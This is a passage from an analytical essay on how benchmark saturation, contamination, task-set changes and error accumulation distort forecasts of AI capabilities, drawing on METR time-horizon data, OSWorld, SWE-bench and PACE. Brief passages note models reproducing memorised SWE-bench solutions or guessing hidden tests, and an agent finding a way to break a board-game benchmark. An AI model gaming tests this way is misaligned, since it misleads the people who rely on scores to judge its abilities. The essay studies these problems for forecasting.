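Real failures are also partly due to chance. Epoch AI found that GPT-5 solved 29% of FrontierMath problems in one attempt but 46% at least once in 32 attempts. Selecting questions that current models fail also favors weaknesses those models happen to share. A new model with different training data may not have them, even if it is no better in general.

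Luck can't explain most of the rise in scores on Humanity's Last Exam, because it would lift them only once, soon after release, and they kept climbing for more than a year. Luck distorts a forecast most when the forecaster measures progress from the models that the designers used to reject questions. The trend line then starts too low and rises too steeply, so the forecast date is too early. Leaving those models out of the trend would remove much of the distortion.

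The same filter lets in questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers one correctly is marked wrong. Reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam didn't have to verify a question's full reasoning if that would take more than five minutes, and roughly 30% of its chemistry and biology answers are probably wrong. Scores in those subjects may therefore level off well below 100%, so a test built this way can hide later progress as well as exaggerate progress in its first year.

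### Answers that models have already seen

Contamination means that a model's training data included the test's questions or answers. The clearest case is SWE-bench Verified, whose problems and solutions are public. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on a test it had helped create.

Progress had slowed to six points in six months, so OpenAI investigated whether the models or the test were responsible. Engineers examined 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model didn't solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. The hidden tests for one problem required a specific function name that the description never gave. The tests for another checked for three repairs, although the description mentioned only one.

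OpenAI then looked for signs of memorisation. When given only a problem's ID number, Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the problem and the official solution word for word. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, in one case after recalling a detail from the software's release notes. All the leading models that OpenAI tested had seen at least some of the problems and solutions.

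The flawed problems come to about 82, or 16% of the test. If nobody could solve them fairly, the highest honest score would be about 84%. Yet Claude Mythos 5 scored 95.5% four months later, so it must have solved at least about 60 of them. It may have remembered the solutions or guessed what the hidden tests required, or the flaws may have been less serious than the engineers thought. We can't tell which from the score, so the dozen or so points above 84% are weak evidence of better programming.

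Some of the improvement was probably real. OpenAI recommends a harder test, SWE-bench Pro, on which it found fewer and milder cases of contamination. Agentpedia lists scores on that test of 69.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 80.3% for Mythos 5, a gain of 11 points. The same two models were seven points apart on SWE-bench Verified.

Keeping questions secret should delay saturation, but the evidence that it does is weak. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, though only four of their 60 were private. Developers can also train on problems similar to those in a test without copying any of them. Akhtar and colleagues think repeated training towards a fixed target partly explains why older benchmarks are more saturated. But the trend with age was modest and not statistically significant, and their data can't show the cause.

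FrontierMath is mostly unpublished, but OpenAI funded it and has exclusive access to some of the problems. Outsiders therefore can't rule out that OpenAI's models have an advantage on it, although the access doesn't show that the company trained on the problems.

Contamination and training aimed at a test both raise the score faster than they improve the underlying skill. If a forecaster uses the score to predict when a danger that depends on that skill will arise, the predicted date will be too early.

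### When one test replaces another

When a new test replaces a saturated one, forecasters need models scored on both tests to connect the two series. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, tried this with six models on MMLU and MMLU-Pro, a harder successor with different answer options. In percentages, a one-point gain on MMLU corresponds to a gain of about 1.3 points on MMLU-Pro. On a logistic scale, gains on the two tests are almost equal. On a logarithmic scale, gains on MMLU-Pro are about twice as large. The underlying scores are the same in all three cases, so the estimated speed of progress across the two tests depends on which scale the forecaster chooses.

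In January 2026, METR changed the tasks it uses to measure models' time horizons, adding 73, removing 15 and revising 53. The measured horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. A hundredfold rise in the horizon takes about 36 months at the old rate and 29 at the new one, so changing the tasks moved the forecast date seven months earlier, even though the models were the same.

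Costa compared the two versions on a logarithmic scale and found a slope of 1.206 (95% interval 1.021 to 1.390). A slope of 1 would mean that the new version multiplied every model's horizon by the same factor. At 1.206, a doubling on the old version corresponds to a 2.3-fold rise on the new one. The comparison uses only seven models, and Costa calculated that a sample that small can reliably detect only slopes that differ from 1 by about 25% or more.

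Two old models account for most of the stretching. In METR's January figures, the five models newer than GPT-4 give a slope of about 1.03 on their own. The change of version therefore has a large effect on a trend that starts with GPT-4 in 2023, and a much smaller effect on one that starts with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025.

Scores on the same test can also vary with the testing conditions. Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Anthropic reported 59.0% on Humanity's Last Exam without tools and 64.5% with them, while Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam* lists Fable 5 at 55.5%. Fable's safeguards pass some questions to a weaker model, which may explain part of the difference. A forecaster who took an earlier score from Artificial Analysis and a later one from Anthropic could mistake a difference in method of up to nine points for progress.

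### Agent tests run out too

The longest tasks in a collection limit the time horizons it can measure, although time horizons were supposed to last longer than exam scores because a task can be any length. METR's current collection has 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more. METR timed people on only five of these and estimated how long the rest would take.

Claude Opus 4.6 came close to exhausting this supply in February 2026. Cotra, who works at METR, counted 19 software tasks longer than eight hours and found that the model had solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Setting an upper limit on a model's horizon requires tasks that it fails, and there were so few of these that the 95% interval around the model's 12-hour estimate runs from 5.3 to 66 hours.

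METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed the estimate, then 14.5 hours, to about eight or 20 hours. The full interval covers 3.6 doublings, or more than 14 months of progress if horizons double every four months.

METR issued its warning about measurements above 16 hours on 8 May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results. Scores flatten when models exhaust an exam, whereas exhausting a set of timed tasks widens the interval around the estimate, and either effect can hide a change in the speed of progress. Lee points out that Opus 4.6's result is above the earlier trend but doesn't show whether progress had really accelerated. The newest point on the graph, which forecasters are most tempted to rely on, is therefore also the least certain, though this doesn't make forecasts systematically early or late.

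Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, and METR is working on them, but they are expensive. METR pays its human testers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost $8,000 or more, and few experienced programmers can spare the month it would take.

Other agent tests are also nearing saturation. Three recent Claude models scored between 83% and 85% on OSWorld-Verified, in which a model operates a desktop computer, and Mythos 5 reached 88% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line tasks, according to R&D World. Agents sometimes find weaknesses in the tests. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mentions that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found a way to break Epoch AI's board game benchmark. Epoch AI has since begun publishing reviews of other organisations' benchmarks.

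### How thin the public record is

Costa wanted to forecast capabilities from training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, but ended up auditing the data. The audit covers 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026. Only seven had both a public estimate of training compute and a METR horizon. None of the 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had a horizon, and 19 of the 27 closed models had no compute estimate.

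The gap for open-weight models is probably smaller than this suggests. Costa used horizons from METR's newer set of tasks, and METR's update log also lists earlier measurements of open-weight DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi models. The missing compute figures are harder to fill in because companies have stopped disclosing them. They are missing for every closed 2026 model in the sample, the models for which a forecaster would most want to check whether an old relationship still holds.

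Costa also counted 71 quantitative results in the record and traced 52 of them, or 73%, to METR's time horizon programme. The 52 appear to be two horizons, at 50% and 80% reliability, for each of 26 models. If each model counted once, METR's share would be 58%. Either way, a flaw in METR's choice of tasks would affect most of the evidence, and there is no second programme of similar length to check it against.

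These percentages describe one author's selection of models and would change with a different selection. Costa names four models that were known at the time but left out, and chose many of the others because they suited the planned analysis of compute and capability. A different selection would probably still contain much the same kind of evidence. Of the 71 results, 62 are benchmark scores and only four come from field experiments, so there is little evidence for checking whether skills outside the tests kept pace.

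## Whether progress on text tests carries over to other kinds of task

Because there are so few field experiments, the next best check is to compare the same models' scores on different kinds of test. If models that get better at mathematics also get better at operating a computer, a forecaster may be able to use progress in one skill to predict when models will reach a given level in the other.

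Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Across 17 benchmarks in Epoch AI's collection, the median rank correlation between two benchmarks is 0.73, where 1 means the two rankings of models are identical. The correlation is nearly as high for benchmarks in different categories, such as mathematics and coding (0.68), as for benchmarks in the same category (0.79).

Statisticians summarise such a pattern with a general factor, a single score that accounts for as much as possible of the variation between models. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, extracts it with principal component analysis. The method starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescales every column to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A computer then finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. If K benchmarks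 all correlate with each other at the same value r, that sum accounts for this share of the total variation:

share = (1 + (K − 1)r) / K

Krakauer found that the first principal component explained 90% of the variance in 19 models' scores on MMLU and four tests of mathematics, coding and science. Five unrelated benchmarks would give 20%, and five that correlate with one another at 0.875 would give 90%. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models and ten benchmarks. In batteries of human cognitive tests, the first component typically explains 40% to 60%.

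The factor looks weaker when the tests are more varied. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* includes tests of computer use, video and a factory-building game, and its first component, general capability, captures only about half the variation in scores. Models that rank high on the second component are better at computer use than their general capability would predict, but worse at video questions and advanced mathematics. This component is called "Claudiness" because the five highest-ranking models were all Claude models.

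Computer use and video are at opposite ends of the second component, although both go beyond text. A forecaster who applied one correction to every non-text skill would get at least one of these two wrong. This evidence is fairly weak, because the second component is only borderline significant. Epoch AI also filled in missing scores using the most similar models, which probably makes the general factor look stronger than it is.

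### Why a shared factor doesn't give a date

A general factor shows which models are better, but not how fast each skill is improving, because the rescaling step removes that information. Suppose a developer releases one model a year, and the models' coding horizons are 10, 80, 640 and 5,120 minutes while their driving horizons are 10, 15, 23 and 35 minutes. The models rank in the same order on both skills, and the logarithms of the horizons correlate almost perfectly, so one factor explains almost all the variation. Yet after three years, the coding horizon is nearly 150 times the driving horizon.

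Including models released over many years also inflates the correlations between benchmarks. Epoch AI warns that models released years apart differ on almost any task, so two benchmarks that both cover GPT-2 and Claude Opus 4.5 will produce mostly the same ranking even if they rank every current model differently.

Krakauer tried to avoid this problem by comparing models from the same period. On four benchmarks, the general factor explained 92% of the variation among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards. Krakauer interprets the drop as a sign that models began to specialise when developers started training them to reason at length. Four models are far too few to show this, though it may be right. With so few, the general factor has to explain at least a third of the variation whatever the scores are, and replacing one model could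 change the result completely. Krakauer calls the findings provisional.

Researchers disagree about how many factors underlie models' benchmark scores. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews work by Burnell and colleagues, who found separate factors for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning in models from 2021 to early 2023. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicts partly to test collections that don't cover the relevant range of abilities. None of these factor analyses tests whether a model can change someone's mind or handle equipment, so a strong general factor is not evidence about either ability.

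### METR's comparison of domains

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, published in July 2025, measured the speed of progress directly. METR chose nine existing benchmarks for which it could estimate how long the tasks take people and find public scores for many leading models. It converted the scores into 50% time horizons and fitted trends to the models that set new records. It also included data on Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving, using a different method.

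For some benchmarks, METR could find only an overall score, so it assumed that success rates fall with task length as steeply as on its own software tasks, and looked for the horizon that would produce the observed score. On METR's own tasks, this shortcut usually came within 25% of the full calculation. It did worse on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, where success rates fall much more steeply with length and the shortcut made growth look too fast. METR avoided this problem by using separate scores for easy, medium and hard questions.

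These were the results in mid-2025:

| Domain | 50% time horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, mathematics and coding | 50 to more than 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Computer use (OSWorld, WebArena) | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla self-driving | Measured by time between failures | About 20 months |
| Video questions | No meaningful horizon | None estimated |

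Software was therefore not unusual among intellectual tasks. Computer use was far behind but improving about as fast, which METR describes as a delay of roughly two years. Driving improved more slowly, at about 0.6 doublings a year. METR found no domain in which growth was clearly slower than exponential.

METR cautions that these results may not generalize to other tasks. Benchmark tasks are nearly always easy to run and score, which makes them easy to train on and probably easier than real work in the same field. METR doesn't know whether AI performance on real work lags by a constant factor or is also improving more slowly. Researchers may also build benchmarks for skills that are about to improve, in which case any collection of benchmarks would overstate typical progress.

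Domains where AI lags matter most to this question, and METR's study included very few. METR identifies OSWorld as the only domain with short time horizons, and its estimate there was especially uncertain because it had no separate scores for short and long tasks. The study also covers almost none of the key skills in management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

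Lewis's objection to capability scales is also stronger when comparing domains, since going from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks may not be the same achievement in driving as in mathematics. The calendar delay between two domains is easier to interpret, because it only requires finding the dates on which AI reached a given task length in each.

### Computer use after 2025

OSWorld gives a model a real desktop and an instruction, such as to edit a document or change a setting, and a program checks the result. Scores on the revised version, OSWorld-Verified, have risen quickly. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which reproduces the official results, lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, at 35.8%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 62.9% in October 2025, and Claude Fable 5 reached 86.0% in August 2026.

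Systems built around models have scored higher. One that made ten attempts at each task and chose among them scored 72.6% in December 2025, close to the 72.4% that people scored on the original OSWorld. By July 2026, the best such system had reached 90.2%. Judged by these percentages alone, computer use would seem to have caught up.

Progress on text tests hasn't carried over to longer computer tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), by XLANG Lab and collaborators, introduces 108 tasks that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes for the original OSWorld tasks. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim by following a written guide, matching receipts to bank charges, finding employee details in an old report and responding to an email that arrives halfway through. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on the shorter tasks in OSWorld-Verified but completed only 20.6% of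 the new ones.

Opus 4.8's two scores are roughly consistent after accounting for task length. If METR's usual slope holds and every task has the median length, 83.5% on two-minute tasks corresponds to a 50% horizon of about 13 minutes, and 20.6% on 1.6-hour tasks corresponds to about 20 minutes. Opus 4.6, an earlier model, already had a software horizon of about 12 hours, which is 35 to 55 times longer.

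This is close to the gap METR found in 2025. By this rough estimate, computer use has improved about as fast as software but has not caught up. Leading models had software horizons of 13 to 20 minutes at some point in 2024, so the delay in mid-2026 was still about two years. The estimate could easily be off by a factor of two or more, because the software horizon is uncertain and OSWorld 2.0 counts a task as complete only if the agent passes all of its roughly 27 checks. A constant delay still fits the data better than a closed gap or a rapidly widening one.

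Newer models do better on the long tasks. Steel's OSWorld 2.0 leaderboard lists an independent run in which Claude Opus 5 completed 31.4% of the tasks, equivalent to a horizon of about 40 minutes by the same rough method. Meta reports 32.0% for Muse Spark 1.3. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 41.7%, but that figure isn't comparable because Anthropic changed some of the tasks and the grading.

Most companies now lead with a partial score, which gives credit for each check passed. OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, up from 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores are not comparable with the 86.0% on OSWorld-Verified, because a partial score can be much higher than the share of tasks finished. Opus 4.8 had a partial score of 54.8% when it was finishing only a fifth of the tasks. By the time Astra came out, models were already close to the maximum score on text tests. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 98%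 on FrontierMath's Tier 4, a set of research-level problems.

Scoring errors explain only a little of the remaining gap. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Qian, 2026) audited 150 recorded failures on five tests of web, office and desktop work and found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong, mostly because the checker had rejected a valid solution. If the same share of Fable 5's recorded failures on OSWorld-Verified were wrong, its score would rise from 86% to about 88%. But checking only the final result can also hide problems along the way. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) scored more than 2,800 intermediate goals instead, and Opus 5 got 75.7%, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld.

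The reasons for failure have changed too. METR's 2025 study suggested that clumsy tools might explain the lag, because OSWorld's creators had traced 75% of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks. Qian found that failures of planning and checking now outnumber clicking errors. In *OSWorld 2.0*, agents usually handled individual actions well but forgot a constraint or missed new information. Better clicking may explain much of the rapid rise in scores on short tasks. If so, scores on long tasks could rise more slowly.

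### Driving and video

Driving is the only series in METR's comparison that measures performance outside a benchmark, and it improves the most slowly. The time between failures doubles 0.6 times a year, so it takes five and a half years to grow tenfold. Anyone who had used the trend in coding to predict when driving would improve would have been years too early.

It is less clear how far this applies to language models. Tesla's system is a specialised product that must react within a fraction of a second, using a computer that fits in a car. Its slow progress may come from those constraints, or from the difficulty of removing rare failures once the common ones are gone. Neither explanation would necessarily hold for a language model that directs a person or a machine through a laboratory procedure.

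There is little newer evidence on whether progress in self-driving has sped up. In September 2026, a headline displayed beside Forlini's (2026) article *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* noted that Tesla's fine print still required drivers to watch the road. That rule is compatible with almost any rate of improvement, since Tesla could keep it for legal reasons long after failures had become rare.

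Performance on video never lagged the way computer use did. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. By naively extrapolating that decline, METR calculated that the score would fall below 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes. This doesn't mean the model had a 1,000-minute time horizon, because a person who can skip through a video may need only a minute to answer a question about an hour of footage.

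METR checked whether irrelevant footage explained why video length had little effect on performance. It ran GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions from CG-Bench, which marks the parts of each video needed for the answer, and found that the length of those parts made almost no difference either. Performance on video questions can't be described by a time horizon, then, because it barely depends on length. A forecaster who assumed that every non-text skill was two years behind would have expected models to become competent at answering questions about long videos later than they did.

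### Predicting agent scores from ordinary questions

Text scores would be more useful to forecasters if they could predict performance on a specific harder task. Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PACE*, using 14 models and 19 benchmarks that don't require an agent. From nearly 60,000 questions, they chose 100 to predict a model's score on each of four agent tests. Three of the tests, including SWE-bench Verified, involve software. The fourth, GAIA, consists of questions that require web browsing and other tools.

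PACE rates each question on relevance and leverage. Relevance is how closely success on the question follows the ranking of models on the agent test. Leverage is how much the question contributes to the main patterns of variation across all the questions. PACE selects some questions for relevance alone and others for the product of relevance and leverage. It then fits a regression to each group and combines the two predictions.

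To test PACE, Song and colleagues left out one model at a time, chose the questions and fitted the regressions using the other 13, and predicted the missing model's score. The predictions were off by an average of 3.8 percentage points. They correctly identified the better of two models 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Running part of the agent test itself costs about 100 times as much for the same accuracy.

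The results were weaker on SWE-bench Verified. The average error was only 2.1 points, but the rank correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.67, which suggests that the models' scores were close together. PACE normally refits its regressions on many resampled versions of the agent test to reduce noise. Without that step, the correlation fell to 0.39, so the result depends heavily on the method used to handle a small sample.

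Of the 100 questions chosen to predict SWE-bench Verified scores, 65 test image understanding and only seven test code generation. Song and colleagues explain that most of the 14 models can already answer the coding questions, so those questions no longer distinguish between them. The image questions seem to predict coding scores because models that are strong overall also solve them, much as shoe size predicts reading ability among children of different ages. A developer could break this correlation by training a model to code better without improving its vision.

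Song and colleagues tested PACE by leaving out one model at a time, and that model could be older than many of the others. They did not test PACE on models released after those used to fit it. All 14 models came out within about a year, so large differences in age can't explain the correlations. PACE is therefore good evidence that text and agent scores are correlated among models of one generation, but not that the correlation lasts. The researchers warn that errors may grow for models with a new design or training method, and recommend refitting PACE regularly.

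Ho and colleagues' conversion from the capability index to time horizons has a similar limitation. They fitted it to a random 60% of the models and checked it on the rest, where it explained 85% of the variation. A fairer test of forecasting would be to fit either method to models released before a certain date and predict the scores of later models.

### One trend with delays, or several trends

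Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and rise together only because customers want all of them and developers pay to train each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

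People who expect one shared trend can point out that many domains are improving quickly, and that computer use stayed about two years behind software while both advanced. If they are right, forecasters would mainly need to estimate the delay between domains. METR's study suggests that where AI can now do only tasks that take people seconds or minutes, it may be able to do tasks that take days or weeks within five years.

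Those who expect separate trends for different kinds of task point to differences in feedback. Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. This is much more expensive when checking a result requires a laboratory experiment or hundreds of human volunteers than when a program can do it. Epoch AI sees slight evidence for this view in the Claude models, since Anthropic's focus on agents and coding didn't make them exceptional at advanced mathematics. It considers developers' heavy spending on specialised training tasks stronger evidence, though that spending could also produce skills that transfer widely.

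Models' improvement at computer use doesn't settle the argument. A program can check most computer tasks, so both sides would have expected models to improve at them once developers began to train for it. Progress in driving, where real-world testing is slow and failures can cause serious harm, fits the second view better. But it is weak evidence, because it is only one data series and comes from a very different kind of system.

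For skills that software can score, the better assumption is that progress follows the same trend as on text tests, after a fairly constant delay. Forecasts based on text tests will then tend to date those skills too early by about the length of the delay. For skills where feedback is hard to get, the delay may grow every year. Models may also already be better at some skills, such as answering questions about long videos, than a forecaster would guess from the general trend.

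Epoch AI proposes testing the two explanations by checking whether scores still follow the general factor on a benchmark of unusual tasks that developers haven't trained models for. But outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual for a model. Benchmarks on which leading models do badly also attract more attention, so the best-known examples of poor carry-over may not be typical.

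## Tests of AI agents on long tasks

Carrying out a long plan is the easiest of the three skills to test with software. Researchers can give an agent a task that takes a person hours or days and have a program check the result. METR's time horizon comes from such tests, and many forecasts of AI risk rely on it. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises that reliance. It quotes the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, calling METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". But most of METR's tasks have had clear goals and automatic scoring. If dangerous plans are harder in ways that these tasks leave out, forecasts based on the tasks will predict dangerous capabilities too early.

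### How errors add up

METR's example of a typical task that takes several hours is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem. A mistake in the first hour can spoil all the later work.

The simplest way to describe this is to assume that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in the minutes a person would need. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that this assumption fitted METR's original results well. It gives the formula:

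probability of success = 2^(−t/h)

Here t is the task's length and h is the model's 50% horizon, which works like a radioactive half-life. A model with a 40-hour horizon succeeds on 50% of 40-hour tasks, 25% of 80-hour tasks and about 6% of 160-hour tasks.

Rearranging the formula gives the longest task on which a model succeeds with probability p:

t = h × log2(1/p)

For 80% reliability, t is about 0.32h, and for 99% it is about 0.014h. The model with a 40-hour horizon is therefore 80% reliable on 13-hour tasks, but 99% reliable only on tasks of about 35 minutes.

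Ord suggests that the failure rate might be constant because a task is a chain of steps, and failing any of them could end the attempt. If an agent gets each step right 97% of the time, it has an even chance of completing about 23 steps in a row. Raising its success rate per step by 1.5 percentage points, to 98.5%, doubles that to about 46 steps.

This is a problem for anyone who uses short text tests to predict how well AI agents will carry out long plans. A rise from 97% to 98.5% looks like a benchmark levelling off, and a few faulty questions could hide it. The forecaster would see almost no progress while the horizon doubled, and predict a date that was too late.

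METR's own short tasks have the same limitation. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 98% of the time on the 82 tasks that take people less than four minutes, and 94% of the time on tasks that take 16 minutes to about an hour. It argues that the shortest tasks now provide almost no information about such a model, and that METR needs many more tasks that take 16 hours to five days.

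### Noticing and repairing mistakes

Calculations that use a constant failure rate count every mistake as final. In practice, an agent can run its code, see an error message and try something else. Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 3% of steps but repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes. Then only 0.3% of steps end the attempt, and the agent has an even chance of completing about 230 steps instead of 23. If it repairs 95% of its mistakes, the number doubles to about 460. Exam questions that can be answered only once can't measure the ability to repair mistakes.

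Hamilton (2026) tested whether the failure rate really is constant by fitting a Weibull curve, which statisticians use to study survival, to METR's data:

probability of success = exp(−(λt)^k)

The value of λ sets the overall failure rate, and k determines how that rate changes during a task. The rate is constant if k equals 1 but falls over time if k is below 1, in which case an agent that has got through the first hour is less likely to fail in the second than it was in the first.

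Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model, and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones. For people it was about 0.37, which means their failure rate fell more steeply as a task went on. Newer models failed much less often overall, but k showed no clear change. Hamilton suggests that people are better at correcting errors. The result persuaded Ord to give up the assumption of a constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026).

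Better error correction is a plausible explanation for the falling failure rate, but differences between tasks can also produce one. Suppose that a model has a high constant failure rate on half of all tasks and a low one on the other half. As tasks get longer, its success rate on the first half soon drops to almost zero. After that, its average success rate falls only as slowly as its success rate on the second half, so the model appears less likely to fail the longer it works. Tasks in METR's data certainly differ in this way, since Nguyen and Fithian found that all of a model's attempts at a task usually had the same result. Hamilton's analysis also uses only the length of each task and whether the agent succeeded, not when it went wrong. It is good evidence against a constant failure rate, but weaker evidence that agents correct their mistakes.

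The shape of the curve matters most for tasks much shorter or longer than the 50% horizon. The table shows what three curves imply for a model with a 40-hour horizon, using typical slopes.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a 160-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate (k = 1) | 13 hours | 35 minutes | 6% |
| Falling failure rate (k = 0.6) | 6 hours | 2 minutes | 20% |
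| METR's logistic curve (β = 0.6) | 8 hours | 12 minutes | 23% |

If AI agents failed at a constant rate throughout a task, their 80% horizon would be about a third of their 50% horizon, but Kwa and colleagues measured a sixth to a quarter. Assuming a constant rate therefore overestimates the agents' reliability on tasks shorter than the 50% horizon and underestimates it on longer ones.

The data don't show which of the other two curves is more accurate. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve was the better fit for seven of the models and the logistic curve for the other seven. Yet Ord reports that the fitted Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long as the fitted logistic curve does.

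The results for Opus 4.6 show why it is hard to tell which curve is right. Given its 12-hour horizon, its predicted success rate on a two-minute task is 99.8% under a constant failure rate, 99.4% under the logistic curve and 98% under the Weibull curve. Its actual success rate on the shortest tasks was 98%, which seems to favour the Weibull curve, but one or two broken tasks out of 82 would lower the score by as much. Hamilton estimates that distinguishing the curves at very high reliability could take more than 10,000 tasks, while METR's January 2026 collection has 228.

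### How reliable a dangerous plan has to be

The 50% horizon gives too early a date for when AI agents could carry out a plan that one mistake would ruin. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at about the same speed as the 50% and 80% horizons, whose trends are very similar. If so, agents would reach 99% reliability on tasks of a given length six to ten doublings after reaching 50%, depending on the curve relating success rate to task length. At one doubling every 3.6 months, the latest estimate for METR's tasks, that is a delay of about two to three years.

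An attacker who can try again without getting caught may need only a success rate well below 50% per attempt. If attempts were independent, ten attempts at a task with a 20% success rate would produce at least one success 89% of the time. Real attempts are much less independent, so retrying helps less, but a forecaster who waits until the 50% horizon reaches the length of the task could still be too late.

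### METR's November 2026 update

In November 2026, METR tried to address both the shortage of long tasks and the tidiness of its tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models on skills relevant to speeding up AI research in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The new collection has tasks estimated to take people far longer than the old ones, as well as more open-ended tasks.

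Progress hasn't slowed on tasks with checkable answers. Faisal (2026), summarising reporting by The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, writes that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles about every 3.6 months. Kwa and colleagues originally estimated a doubling time of about seven months, though press accounts present the newer figure as the continuation of a four-month trend.

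Kwa and colleagues used a month of work, or 167 hours, as their threshold. Going from a 40-hour working week to 167 hours takes just over two doublings, or about seven months at 3.6 months per doubling. If the trend is counted from Astra's release in September 2026, models would reach the threshold in spring 2027. The earliest date in Kwa and colleagues' forecast was mid-2028, so the original trend seems to have given dates that were too late for long software tasks that a program can check.

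The new doubling time is less certain than it looks. METR's previous change of tasks shortened the estimated doubling time even though the models were the same, so the latest change of tasks could explain part of the new speed-up. Faisal also reports that most of the human completion times in the new collection are estimates. If those estimates were accurate for one-hour tasks but twice the true time for week-long tasks, a true doubling time of 4.4 months would appear to be 3.6 months.

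The results were worse on tasks that require judgement. In one test, models designed new AI evaluations and METR staff scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR employees considered none of the designs useful. It also reports that Claude Opus 5.5 reached a grade that METR calls "borderline above the bar". Both findings can be true only if the bar was lower than the standard a design must meet for METR to use it. Faisal's account supports this reading, since it describes the designs as not good enough for METR to use and treats the grade as a sign of progress.

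Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Success in both tests depends on an expert's opinion, so it is harder to train for than success that a program can confirm. Newsroom America says choosing a new research direction is also hard to train for, because the benefits may take a long time to appear.

The published grades don't establish Faisal's conclusion that AI is improving far more slowly at work of this kind. A year earlier, every model's evaluation designs were "clearly below the bar", so the best model has moved from clear failure to the borderline in about twelve months. We can't calculate how fast that is without knowing how far apart the grades are. The results show that AI lags at such work, which makes the forecast dates for it too early, but they leave open whether AI is also improving at it more slowly. There are only a few judgement tasks, and METR's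 Matt Putz expects trends on them to remain difficult to establish.

### Messy tasks and work judged as a whole

METR had already reported signs of the same problem. Its older tasks leave out much that most jobs involve, such as earlier conversations, unwritten knowledge and cooperation with other people. Models did worse on Kwa and colleagues' messier tasks but improved at a similar rate, which suggests that performance on messy tasks lags behind performance on cleaner ones by a roughly constant time. However, even the messier tasks had automatic scoring.

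A separate weakness is that automatic scoring checks only what its designers specified. METR reports that agents' performance falls substantially when people judge the work as a whole. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that human maintainers rejected half of the code changes that had passed SWE-bench's tests, citing poor code quality and violations of the projects' conventions.

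The effect on a forecast could be much larger than a halved score suggests. Suppose maintainers reject half of the passing work at every task length. An agent that passes the tests 80% of the time would produce acceptable work only 40% of the time, and even an agent that always passes would reach only 50%. No improvement in the test score would give it a useful 50% horizon for acceptable work. If maintainers reject less of the work on short tasks, or less of the work of newer models, the rejections would only delay when agents reach a given horizon. A single rejection rate can't distinguish these cases. Maintainers also reject code written by people, so the fair comparison is with the share of human changes they would accept.

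The standard may be lower for harmful plans. Badly organised code can still break into a computer, and an attacker doesn't need a maintainer's approval. Human judgement of the whole work therefore matters most for forecasts of automated AI research, where other researchers need to build on the results. OpenAI has reported a similar gap between METR's original tasks and the work its employees assign to models.

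### Two tests of AI research

Two tests published in October 2026 seem to give conflicting results on how close models are to automating research. Epoch AI, in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent one developed by humans, which the models hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%.

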